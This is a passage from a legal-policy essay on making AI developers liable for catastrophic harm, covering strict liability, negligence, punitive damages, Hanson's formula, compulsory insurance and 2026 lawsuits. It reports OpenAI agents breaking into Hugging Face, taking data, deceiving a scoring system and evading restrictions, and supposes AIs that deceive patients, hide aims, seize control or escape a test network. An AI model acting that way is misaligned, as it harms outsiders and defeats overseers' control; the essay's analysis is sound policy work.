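Liability also does not make a developer pay for the pressure it puts on competitors. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese laboratories learn enough from them to get closer to the frontier. OpenAI responds by moving faster and with less caution, and its next system causes harm. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm. He suggests international coordination and antitrust exemptions to reduce the racing that liability does not deter.

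### Developers abroad

A foreign company that sells to American customers can be sued in an American court, which may be able to seize its American assets. A developer with no business or property in the United States has much less to fear from a lawsuit there. If American companies waited a year and a foreign company released a similar model with the same 2 per cent risk, Americans would lose the earnings and still face that risk.

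Weil accepts that tort law can't solve this problem alone. He suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts it is practical. He also expects private lawsuits to become less useful if governments nationalise AI development.

The Trump administration treats competition with China as a reason to regulate lightly. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* quotes a December 2025 executive order under which AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The strength of this argument depends on how far behind foreign developers are. If Jack Clark was right that Chinese open-source models would match Anthropic's at hacking within a year and a half, a one-year delay could use up most of that lead.

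However, Weil's story about Meta also suggests that foreign laboratories learn from American releases. If so, an American delay might slow them too, especially if it postponed an open-weight release. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would be smaller for a foreign developer already close to the frontier.

### Late damages and doubtful courts

The developer in the example was certain that it would have to pay for an accident. A real developer would have doubts, since no court has yet applied the label to AI. It would also know that lawsuits take years. For both reasons, it would give less weight to a possible judgment.

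Let s be the share of the harm that the developer counts when deciding. Releasing now is worth 3 − 4s billion dollars to it and waiting is worth 2.2 − s billion, so it waits only if s is above about 27 per cent. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one in four chance that a court would apply the label, and expects to pay nothing if the court does not, because it was careful. Then s is 25 per cent, and the developer releases now because that is worth $2 billion, while waiting is worth $1.95 billion.

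Late payment has a similar effect. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 39 cents today. If the developer were sure that the label applied, the delay alone would not change its decision. But if there is also an even chance that the court rejects the label, s falls to about 19 per cent. The early release is then worth about $2.2 billion and waiting about $2 billion, so the developer releases early.

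The label would therefore affect timing much more if developers knew in advance that it applied. Weil similarly argues for legislation over waiting for judges, since companies respond to the liability they expect and a statute can settle the rule before anyone is hurt. He also suggests compulsory insurance, whose premiums would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers would then pay at the time of deployment, which would largely remove the problem of late damages.

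### The case against slowing down

The delay example counted only the developer and the possible victims. If a model would help researchers find a treatment, a year's delay makes patients wait a year longer for it, and some may die in the meantime. In the example, waiting leaves society $2.2 billion better off before counting losses like these, so early release is better if they exceed that amount. A strictly liable developer would still wait unless a subsidy made up the difference, because it doesn't collect the benefits that early release brings to other people.

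Strict liability might also favour the richest companies. Under Weil's insurance proposal, a developer could not deploy a system unless it found an affordable policy or persuaded investors to provide enough capital to cover the risk without one. An established company with large reserves would find this easier than a new competitor would. Having fewer developers might reduce racing, but it might also raise prices and give the remaining companies more power.

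Without compulsory insurance, small companies could have the advantage instead. A small company can't lose more than it owns, so a possible $200 billion judgment may worry it less than it worries a large one. The cost of computing power already keeps most newcomers away from the frontier, whatever the liability rule.

Research on other industries suggests that more liability can go with more innovation, up to a point. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore found that among American manufacturers, low to moderate liability costs went with more spending on research, and very high costs with less. The higher spending makes sense if some of the research was meant to make products safer.

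Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found a stronger negative effect in medical implants. After litigation sharply increased the liability risk for companies that supplied polymers for implants, patenting of new implants fell substantially, though patenting of new polymers did not change significantly. Implants were a small part of the suppliers' business, so they could stop selling to implant makers without losing much revenue. A frontier developer is less likely to abandon its main product, but a cloud company that rents it computing power might act more like the polymer suppliers if liability extended to cloud companies.

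These studies concern product liability, and they don't show whether the inventions that were never made would have been worth their risks. They suggest that how much companies expect to pay matters more than whether they are liable at all. If frontier AI is as dangerous as its developers have warned, the expected payments would be very large and would probably slow development to some extent.

### Asking for a slower pace

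Strict liability would let a developer proceed at any speed if it was willing to pay for the harm. In 2026 many people, including the heads of some AI companies, asked for more direct restraint. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The letter *Pacing the Frontier* is part of the same campaign. In October, Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) dismissed the executives' call as "lip service".

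An appeal of this kind doesn't depend on any category of tort law, but an agreement between competitors to slow down can raise antitrust problems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026) reported on 16 November that a federal judge in California had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from a proposed class action by AI users, which may be the same lawsuit. Strict liability has an advantage here because each company would respond to its own expected damages, without needing an agreement.

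A frontier developer will also sometimes pause without being strictly liable. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). No court had ordered the pause, and OpenAI did not cite the ultrahazardous label as a reason. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can resume training while its rivals' models are still less safe than they could be.

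### Florida's request and the later lawsuits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wanted a court to make that decision instead of OpenAI. He had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the safety of ChatGPT. Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. On 28 September, three days after OpenAI announced its pause, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued.

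Florida Attorney General Uthmeier has requested an emergency order that would stop OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. The order would also place several restrictions on ChatGPT, including a ban on offering it to minors in Florida. Uthmeier cited Altman's own calls for a slower pace as a reason to grant the request, arguing in his motion that the companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

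Altman's statements help Florida show that the danger is serious, but they don't settle whether a court should restrain only his company. A developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, as the $6 billion prize example shows. OpenAI replied that it would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

Florida does not appear to rely on the ultrahazardous label. Blaze Media reports allegations of gross negligence, defective design and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety). Dickerson also describes consumer-protection claims. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, and no ruling on it is known as of December 2026.

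Eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, each suing OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. No one yet knows how to guarantee this for very capable systems, so such an order could last a long time.

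On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. According to Bot Mutiny, the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include building systems that improve themselves, developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, says the companies are also causing a public nuisance, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. No ruling is known.

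The proposals that rely on the label are Porcaro's article in Tech Policy Press and Tsalidis's model bill. Both would make developers pay for harm without requiring a judge to set a date or a limit on capability. The label also fits awkwardly with a demand for a freeze, because Bohlen reserved it for activities useful enough to justify their unavoidable danger, and a plaintiff who wants to stop frontier development is arguing that the danger is not justified.

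An injunction could delay a release that strict liability would not. In the racing example, a strictly liable developer released its model early because it expected to gain $2 billion even after paying for the harm. A court order would prevent that early release regardless of how much the developer expected to earn, and an order against all the leading American companies would also stop much of the domestic race.

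But a judge would have to define what makes one model "more capable" than another and decide when to lift the order. Under the nonprofits' proposed rule, a company might have to withhold a model that was better at medical research even if it was no better at hacking. Under strict liability, the developer could release that model if the added danger was small. Like the label, an order could also fail if a foreign developer beyond the court's reach kept going.

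## What happens when the harm is too large to pay for

Liability can deter a developer only if somebody is left to sue and the developer has the money to pay. If an AI system kills everyone, neither strict liability nor negligence can make its developer pay. Porcaro admitted that his proposal does not address this existential risk.

Liability also fails in disasters far smaller than extinction. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable". A disaster might leave no working courts, or cost more than anyone could pay. As he understood it in 2024, the largest insurance policies covered about $10 billion. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, noted that American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that rate, $10 billion would cover a thousand deaths, while an accident that killed a million people would cost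 $10 trillion.

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court would award. Weil pointed out in Noema that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care if the accident gets worse.

Ramakrishnan uses this problem to argue for negligence over strict liability. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, an accident would bankrupt the developer in either case, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan thinks even a modestly better chance of escaping liability would be a significant incentive to choose the safer release.

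If the developer has $900 billion and the safer release makes a negligence verdict ten percentage points less likely, it expects to save 1 per cent × 10 per cent × $900 billion = $900 million. It would therefore give up at most $900 million in profit to be safer, even though the safer release prevents $40 billion of expected harm.

### A $200 billion accident and a $5 billion company

Ramakrishnan gives a more detailed example in a footnote. A developer has assets of $5 billion, and an accident would cause $200 billion of harm. Without precautions the risk is 2 per cent. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, and the expected costs follow from his figures:

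| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer's expected cost is the price of the regime plus $5 billion times the chance of losing it. For the basic regime, that is $10 million plus 1 per cent of $5 billion, or $60 million. Doing nothing would cost the developer $100 million, so strict liability makes it adopt the basic regime. But the comprehensive regime would be far better for society, whose expected cost includes the whole $200 billion loss.

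Under negligence, the result depends on what courts require. Suppose a developer that meets the standard pays nothing after an accident, and one that falls short loses everything. If courts require the advanced regime, the developer buys it, because it costs $50 million and the expected loss under the basic regime is $60 million. In that case, negligence works better than strict liability. If courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer keeps the basic one and risks bankruptcy, because complying would cost $200 million and the expected loss is still $60 million.

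Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. A company with so little to lose would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive regime, even if doing so guaranteed it no liability. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if courts require less care than the danger warrants.

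Uncertain verdicts weaken the incentive further. If a developer with the basic regime is sure to lose in court, the advanced regime is worth paying for only if it brings the chance of losing below 40 per cent. If the developer with the basic regime has a one in ten chance of winning, the advanced regime has to bring the chance of losing below 20 per cent. A jury that has just heard about a $200 billion disaster may be less lenient than either case requires. Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that good safety practice offers some protection against insolvency. In this example, that argument would justify the advanced regime only if the company would then be likely to win in court.

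Larger assets strengthen strict liability more than they strengthen negligence. Under strict liability, a developer with more than $37.5 billion to lose would choose the comprehensive regime on its own. Under negligence, a developer with more than $30 billion to lose would choose it, provided that courts required it. If courts required only the advanced regime, the developer would do no more than that, however large its assets.

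Google and Meta are worth far more than $5 billion, but the worst accidents could also cost far more than $200 billion. If every dollar figure in the example were a hundred times larger, the developer would make the same choices. An AI company's market value may also overstate what victims could collect, because much of that value depends on future earnings that a disaster could wipe out.

The earlier example of a year's delay assumed that the developer could pay for the whole accident. If a strictly liable developer had only $5 billion to lose, it would expect to gain $2.9 billion by releasing its model immediately and about $2.2 billion by waiting, so it would not wait.

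### Punitive damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil's main remedy is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because there might be no courts left to order payment afterward. When a smaller accident shows that a system could have caused much greater harm, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some fall ill and sue. The system's misalignment did limited damage, but its developer could not have been confident of that beforehand.

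Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*. The punitive damages S for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could pay for, such as a one in a million chance of extinction multiplied by the value of what would be lost.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
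- CT is the total expected harm that victims could recover in court.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1.
- EA is the average of the same measure over all the harms that victims could recover.

Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so N is $100 million. It also has a one in 100 chance of a smaller accident that injures one person and causes $5 million of harm. CP is $5 million, and CT is 1 per cent of that, or $50,000, so CP/CT is 100. If EP equals EA, the punitive award is $100 million × 100 = $10 billion. The developer has a one in 100 chance of paying it, so its expected payment before release is $100 million, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

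Weil's post defines CT as *expected* harm but later treats it as the harm the system has *actually* done. On the second reading, CT would be $5 million, the award would be $100 million, and the developer would expect to pay only $1 million. Only the first reading makes developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, which is Weil's aim.

The last fraction in the formula makes punitive damages largest for the most revealing accidents. If EA is 0.5, an injury with an EP of 1 would bring an award of $20 billion in the same example, and one with an EP of 0.2 would bring $4 billion. A developer that made small accidents less common would save on ordinary compensation, but its expected punitive damages would stay the same unless it eliminated those accidents. To lower them, it would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

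But the developer also has to be able to pay the punitive award. If it has $5 billion in assets and the smaller accident has a one in 100 chance of happening, its expected payment is at most $50 million, half the risk in the example. Extinction is much harder to cover. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, so a one in a million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion, even without counting future generations. If the only related accident had a one in 100 chance of happening, the award would have to be $8 trillion. The method works best when smaller accidents are common and the catastrophe is very unlikely.

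### Whether a court could award them

Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which are worse than ordinary negligence. A plaintiff who relies on strict liability because the developer was careful can hardly claim that it was also reckless. Weil considers abolishing this requirement a much bigger request than strict liability, and he said in the AXRP interview that courts were unlikely to agree. He noted that courts had not followed a better-known argument, by Shavell and the economist Polinsky, for using punitive damages to correct weak deterrence.

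Some developers may face punitive damages under current law anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite them if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it could not reduce the risk. But those damages would punish the developer for going ahead despite a known danger, and existing law does not tie their size to the chance of a catastrophe.

The due process clause is another obstacle because, Weil says, it limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In the example, the punitive award is 2,000 times the $5 million in compensation. Even if courts allowed a ratio of 100 to 1, the victim could receive only $500 million in punitive damages, and the developer would expect to pay $5 million for a $100 million risk.

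A state legislature could abolish the recklessness requirement, but it couldn't override the Constitution. Weil suggests that a statute might still help, because the Supreme Court is partly concerned with whether defendants had fair notice of the penalty. A statute would answer a developer's claim that it had no warning, but whether it would justify an award thousands of times larger than the harm is less clear.

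Juries would also have to estimate N. If the developer's expert says the chance of the $10 trillion disaster was one in ten million and the plaintiff's expert says one in 100,000, the award is either $100 million or $10 billion. Weil proposes that specialists list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each one, whether the model is capable of it and how likely it would be to do it. The sum of these estimates would be a minimum, since the list would miss some possibilities. The jury would have to rely on what a reasonable developer should have known at the time.

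When a developer is near insolvency, errors in damage awards reduce what it expects to pay. A company with $5 billion pays the same whether the jury awards $10 billion or $100 billion, but it benefits in full from every award that is too low. Weil isn't very worried about errors because developers respond to the average award they expect, so awards that are too high and too low should roughly cancel out. They don't cancel out when the company can't pay the higher awards.

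Another problem is that some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first. Weil's examples of useful warnings include a system that tries to take control and fails, and one that pursues a narrow task even if that means getting caught. A more capable system might hide its aims until it could succeed. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that it is hard to address uninsurable risks through liability if such warnings are unlikely. In the interview, he added that developers might prevent small accidents without fixing the causes of large ones.

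Developers would pay a tax on dangerous models whether or not anything went wrong, so the tax would not depend on a warning. Filan raised this option, and Weil replied that nobody can yet measure a model's danger well enough before release. Two models of the same size may differ greatly in safety, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Weil expects an accident to reveal more about the risk. Waiting for that evidence is reasonable when accidents are likely, but it does not help with a system that makes no mistakes until the catastrophe.

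### A formula without a probability

The economist Robin Hanson wanted a policy that people could support whether or not they expected AI to cause extinction. In *Foom Liability*, he considers an AI that improves itself very quickly, hides its changed aims from its owner and then kills everyone. He argues that a scenario with so many specific steps probably has many near misses, in which the AI tries one of the steps and fails. He proposes strict liability for such accidents, with damages that rise as they come closer to the full disaster:

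D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total the owner owes, H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose. N, which differs from Weil's N, is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm: the system improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owner for control, stole someone else's property, or was monitored negligently by its owner.

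If H and M are both $10 million and F is 3, an accident that meets none of the conditions costs $20 million. Meeting four conditions raises the total to $1.62 billion, and meeting all eight raises it to about $131 billion. Hanson would also require insurance, since few owners could pay such sums. He later added that most of the money should go to a much broader group than the victims.

A jury applying this formula would have to decide how many of the conditions were met, though it would not need to estimate the probability of extinction. Each condition met triples the damages. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents clearly acted as agents, took data that belonged to someone else and tried to deceive a scoring system. It is debatable whether OpenAI's monitoring was negligent, and whether getting round its restrictions counts as fighting for control. With the same values for H, M and F, OpenAI would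 owe $540 million if three conditions were met and $4.86 billion if five were.

Weil objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree, that there is no good reason to weight them equally, and that the formula tracks the risk only loosely. He is right that the formula is arbitrary. His own has a better target, but it requires figures that nobody can estimate well. Filan suggested looking for a simpler formula that roughly matched Weil's, and Weil agreed that a legislature could enact one if its inputs were easier to estimate.

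Hanson also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that advanced AI will kill everyone, as saying he could see such a regime helping if it applied worldwide.

### Requiring insurance

Compulsory insurance would make a developer show in advance that somebody can pay for an accident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends it for certain uses of AI, alongside strict liability for some harms and wider punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. If a developer's leaders don't believe their model is dangerous, the threat of damages may not worry them, but they would still have to convince an outside insurer.

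After the Hugging Face break-in, Weil argued that the duty to insure should begin with internal deployment and perhaps earlier. A duty that began at release would not have applied to that incident. He has also suggested that a regulator could base the amount of cover on the worst harm a model might do.

Insurance can improve the choice in Ramakrishnan's example, depending on how the insurer sets its price. Suppose the developer must buy $10 billion of cover, and the insurer checks its precautions and charges a premium equal to the payment it expects to make. The premium is $100 million with the basic regime, $50 million with the advanced one and $10 million with the comprehensive one. The developer still stands to lose its own $5 billion. Including the precautions themselves, its total expected costs are $160 million, $125 million and $215 million, so it moves up to the advanced regime. It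 would choose the comprehensive regime only if it had to buy more than $32.5 billion of cover.

If the insurer instead charged the same premium whatever the developer did, the developer would go back to the basic regime. Economists call this moral hazard, a weaker incentive to be careful when somebody else pays.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Trout recommends requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents. The requirement should encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. It should also forbid pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because they would add little outside money or scrutiny. Trout finds that insurance works best when liability doesn't depend on fault or falls on only one party, which is a point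 in favour of the ultrahazardous label. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

The main difficulty is that insurers may not sell enough cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most insurance for AI agents is accidental, because ordinary cyber and liability policies don't mention agents and so may cover harm that insurers never priced. Insurers have started to exclude this harm, which leaves their customers without protection. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a single defect could cause claims from thousands of customers at once. The paper advises insurers to exclude losses from failures at these suppliers until such losses become insurable.

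Past claims are also a poor guide to prices because the technology changes so quickly. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks agents can finish on their own doubles about every four months. They would base prices partly on tests of what a system does, as insurers do when they pay experts to attack a client's network. They think policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate. For biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a loss of control over AI, they expect other arrangements to be necessary, such as a mutual insurer for frontier developers and government support.

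Insurance policies worth billions of dollars would help after an accident like the one at Hugging Face. They might not be enough to move the developer in Ramakrishnan's example to the comprehensive regime, and they would be almost irrelevant to a $10 trillion disaster. If a legislature required more coverage than insurers sell, that would amount to a ban. One writer on the website LessWrong first thought that Hanson's proposal was close to a total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to a likely pause, and suggested that the most ambitious developers should carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance.

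The Future of Life Institute's model bill addresses only part of this problem. Tsalidis warns of harm that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", but her summary of the bill lists neither compulsory insurance nor punitive damages.

### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act, which Henson proposed as a model for AI, combines compulsory insurance, a shared industry fund and a cap on liability. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives figures as of July 2025:

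- The owners of each plant site buy $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year.
- If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, which makes roughly $15 billion.
- A court can add up to 5 per cent to each reactor's share, which brings the total to more than $16 billion.

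Reactor owners pay into the shared fund only after an accident, in yearly installments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), they owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, or about $2.3 billion a year across all reactors, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Congress decides whether to provide money above the cap, and the Act doesn't say where that money would come from.

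The first layer worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers paid evacuated families for living expenses and later paid people for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, about half of the $140 million of private insurance then available. No accident has yet reached the shared fund, so nobody knows how well it would work after a large one.

The cap works as a subsidy. Suppose a plant has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $116 billion. The scheme would pay $16 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $100 billion. The cap is therefore worth $10 million a year to the owner, several times the average insurance premium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that the cap helped to encourage private investment, as a subsidy would. A similar cap for AI would encourage developers to build more dangerous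 models than they would if they had to pay for all the harm.

But bankruptcy also caps what a developer pays, and it leaves victims with no fund to draw on. If a developer has $5 billion, its victims would do better under a $16 billion limit with the money to meet it than under unlimited liability that the developer can't pay. The subsidy objection is much stronger for a developer that could pay more than $16 billion itself. A legislature could answer it by requiring the insurance and the shared fund without limiting what victims can claim from the developer's own assets.

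Sharing the cost among companies also weakens the incentive to be careful. A nuclear plant that causes an accident owes the shared fund no more per reactor than any other plant. If five frontier developers split a $16 billion bill equally, each would pay $3.2 billion. If the developer in Ramakrishnan's example could lose only that much, it would choose the basic regime, with an expected cost of $42 million, over the advanced one at $66 million. But each developer would also have a reason to care about its rivals' safety, since it would pay for a fifth of their accidents. A mutual that could inspect its members and charge careless ones more would make better use of that interest than equal shares would.

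Nuclear accidents are also easier to identify than AI incidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" covered by the insurance. A release of radiation comes from a known plant, but a cyberattack might involve one company's model, another company's software and a criminal who combined them. Similar models might also fail at several developers in the same week, and each developer would then need the others' money to pay its own victims.

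## Whether negligence law could do the same work

Insurance and shared funds pay victims only after someone has established that the developer is liable. Under negligence law, victims have to prove that the developer was careless, and supporters of the ultrahazardous label doubt that they usually could. If courts made carelessness easier to prove, victims would need the label much less.

### What the victim has to prove

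A negligence plaintiff must show what a careful developer would have done, that the defendant didn't do it, and that the omission caused her injury. Weil thinks this is hard in a field where even developers can't verify whether a model is aligned. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in training, evaluating and containing a frontier model, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

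In July, Weil thought Hugging Face's strongest argument was that OpenAI had unreasonably relaxed its models' safeguards, but he wasn't sure that relaxing them was unreasonable. Much better evidence of carelessness came out only in August, when OpenAI disclosed, among other things, that staff had let the test continue after an alert in June. A plaintiff can demand internal documents once a lawsuit is under way, but she has to know enough to start one, and she has to pay people to interpret the documents.

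A developer can't defeat a negligence claim simply by showing that its rivals were no more careful. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. They argue that voluntary standards for managing AI risk can carry legal weight in the same way, even if no statute requires them.

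An expert witness still has to explain to the jury what precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan expects victims to struggle to find such witnesses. Former employees of the frontier developers founded many of the organisations that test models independently, and some may still own shares in their old employers. These organisations also rely on the developers' goodwill for access to the models.

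He is less worried that models are opaque. When a person makes a mistake, nobody has to explain what happened in their brain. When people sue over a car's design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the overall fatality rate. The worst facts about the Hugging Face break-in are also of this kind.

Causation is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a week of safety tests, and its model later gives someone advice that injures her. She has to show that the tests would have prevented the injury by exposing the flaw and leading the developer to fix it or hold the model back. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil treats this as a reason to prefer strict liability, under which the injured person would only have to show that the model caused the injury.

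Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the causation requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain didn't search for a crewman who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court made the defendant pay full damages.

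On this reasoning, the skipped tests would be enough to get the injured user's case to a jury. Ramakrishnan concedes that Calabresi's version of the rule may be unusually generous to plaintiffs, but points out that judges tend to be lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. A strict liability plaintiff might offer no such evidence, and he speculates that judges would then dismiss more cases for weak proof of causation.

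### Treating the misconduct as evidence

Ramakrishnan accepts that the cost of proving carelessness can deter victims with good claims. His remedy builds on the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer carelessness from the accident itself, even if she has no idea how it happened, because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless somebody was careless. One version of the rule requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. Ramakrishnan prefers the Third Restatement's version, which applies to accidents that ordinarily result from the negligence of people in the defendant's position.

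He would let a victim reach the jury once she shows that a model malfunctioned. A court could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong, such as fraud) if a human did it. It could also define it as conduct that violated a clear expectation of safety, or that went against the developer's specific intentions. The Hugging Face agents would probably qualify under any of these definitions, since OpenAI's specification forbade what they did.

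In the milder version of the proposal, the jury may find for the victim without further evidence of carelessness, but the victim still loses if the jury can't decide whether the developer was careless. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves that it probably took reasonable care.

Whether it is fair to infer carelessness from a malfunction depends on how often a careful developer's models malfunction. Suppose a careless developer and a careful one each run 100 tests, and the careless developer's agents break into outside systems in five of them. If the careful developer's agents do so in one test, the careless developer accounts for five of the six break-ins, and the inference is a good one. If they do so in four, the careless developer accounts for only five of nine, and the inference is weaker.

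The presumption therefore works best when care can remove much of the danger, which is also when the ultrahazardous label is least fitting. If care can't remove much of it, the victim has to argue that going ahead was itself careless, which is disputed. The evidence from Hugging Face favours the presumption.

### One break-in under each rule

Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills on an isolated network. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into a cold-storage company's computers to use their processing power, and disrupts the refrigeration, spoiling $1 million worth of food. The developer had an automated monitor but hadn't switched it on. Because the spoiled food is property damage, the rule against recovering purely financial losses doesn't stop the cold-storage company from suing.

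| Rule | What the company must prove | What the developer can still argue | If the jury can't tell whether the developer was careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer's agent did the damage, a careful developer would have used the monitor, and the monitor would have prevented the damage | It took reasonable care, or the alarm would have come too late | Developer wins |
| Malfunction rule, milder version | The developer's agent did the damage, through conduct that would be a crime in a human | It took reasonable care | Developer wins |
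| Malfunction rule, stronger version | The same | It took reasonable care, which it must now prove | Company wins |
| Strict liability | The developer's agent did the damage, and the damage is of the kind that makes such tests ultrahazardous | The agent belonged to someone else, the harm was of a different kind, or the company was careless too | Makes no difference |

The table assumes that a court or legislature has already classified such tests as ultrahazardous. It also simplifies causation under the malfunction rule. Calabresi reasons from a known careless act, but the presumption exists so that the company needn't identify one. The difference may matter little in practice, because juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict.

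Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so the cost of proof can decide whether the company sues at all. Suppose an ordinary negligence suit would cost it $600,000 and give it an even chance of recovering the $1 million. It would expect to lose $100,000, so it wouldn't sue. If the malfunction rule halved the cost and raised its chance of winning to 60 per cent, it would expect to gain $300,000. Under strict liability, with a cost of $200,000 and a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would expect to gain $700,000. In this invented example, most of the improvement under the malfunction rule comes from cheaper proof, which is what Ramakrishnan wants the rule to achieve.

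If the developer had switched the monitor on and its staff had acted on every alarm, the company suing it would probably lose under both versions of the malfunction rule, but it would still win under strict liability. No presumption about evidence can remove that difference between negligence and strict liability.

If the agent had only copied the company's files, the company would probably recover nothing under any of these rules. Ramakrishnan describes a similar case in which a model keeps entering a database without damaging it, and the owner spends heavily to understand the threat. He wants courts to recognise a new duty on developers to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. In support, he cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against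 an investment bank over an employee's fraud because the bank knew or should have known that he was especially likely to commit it.

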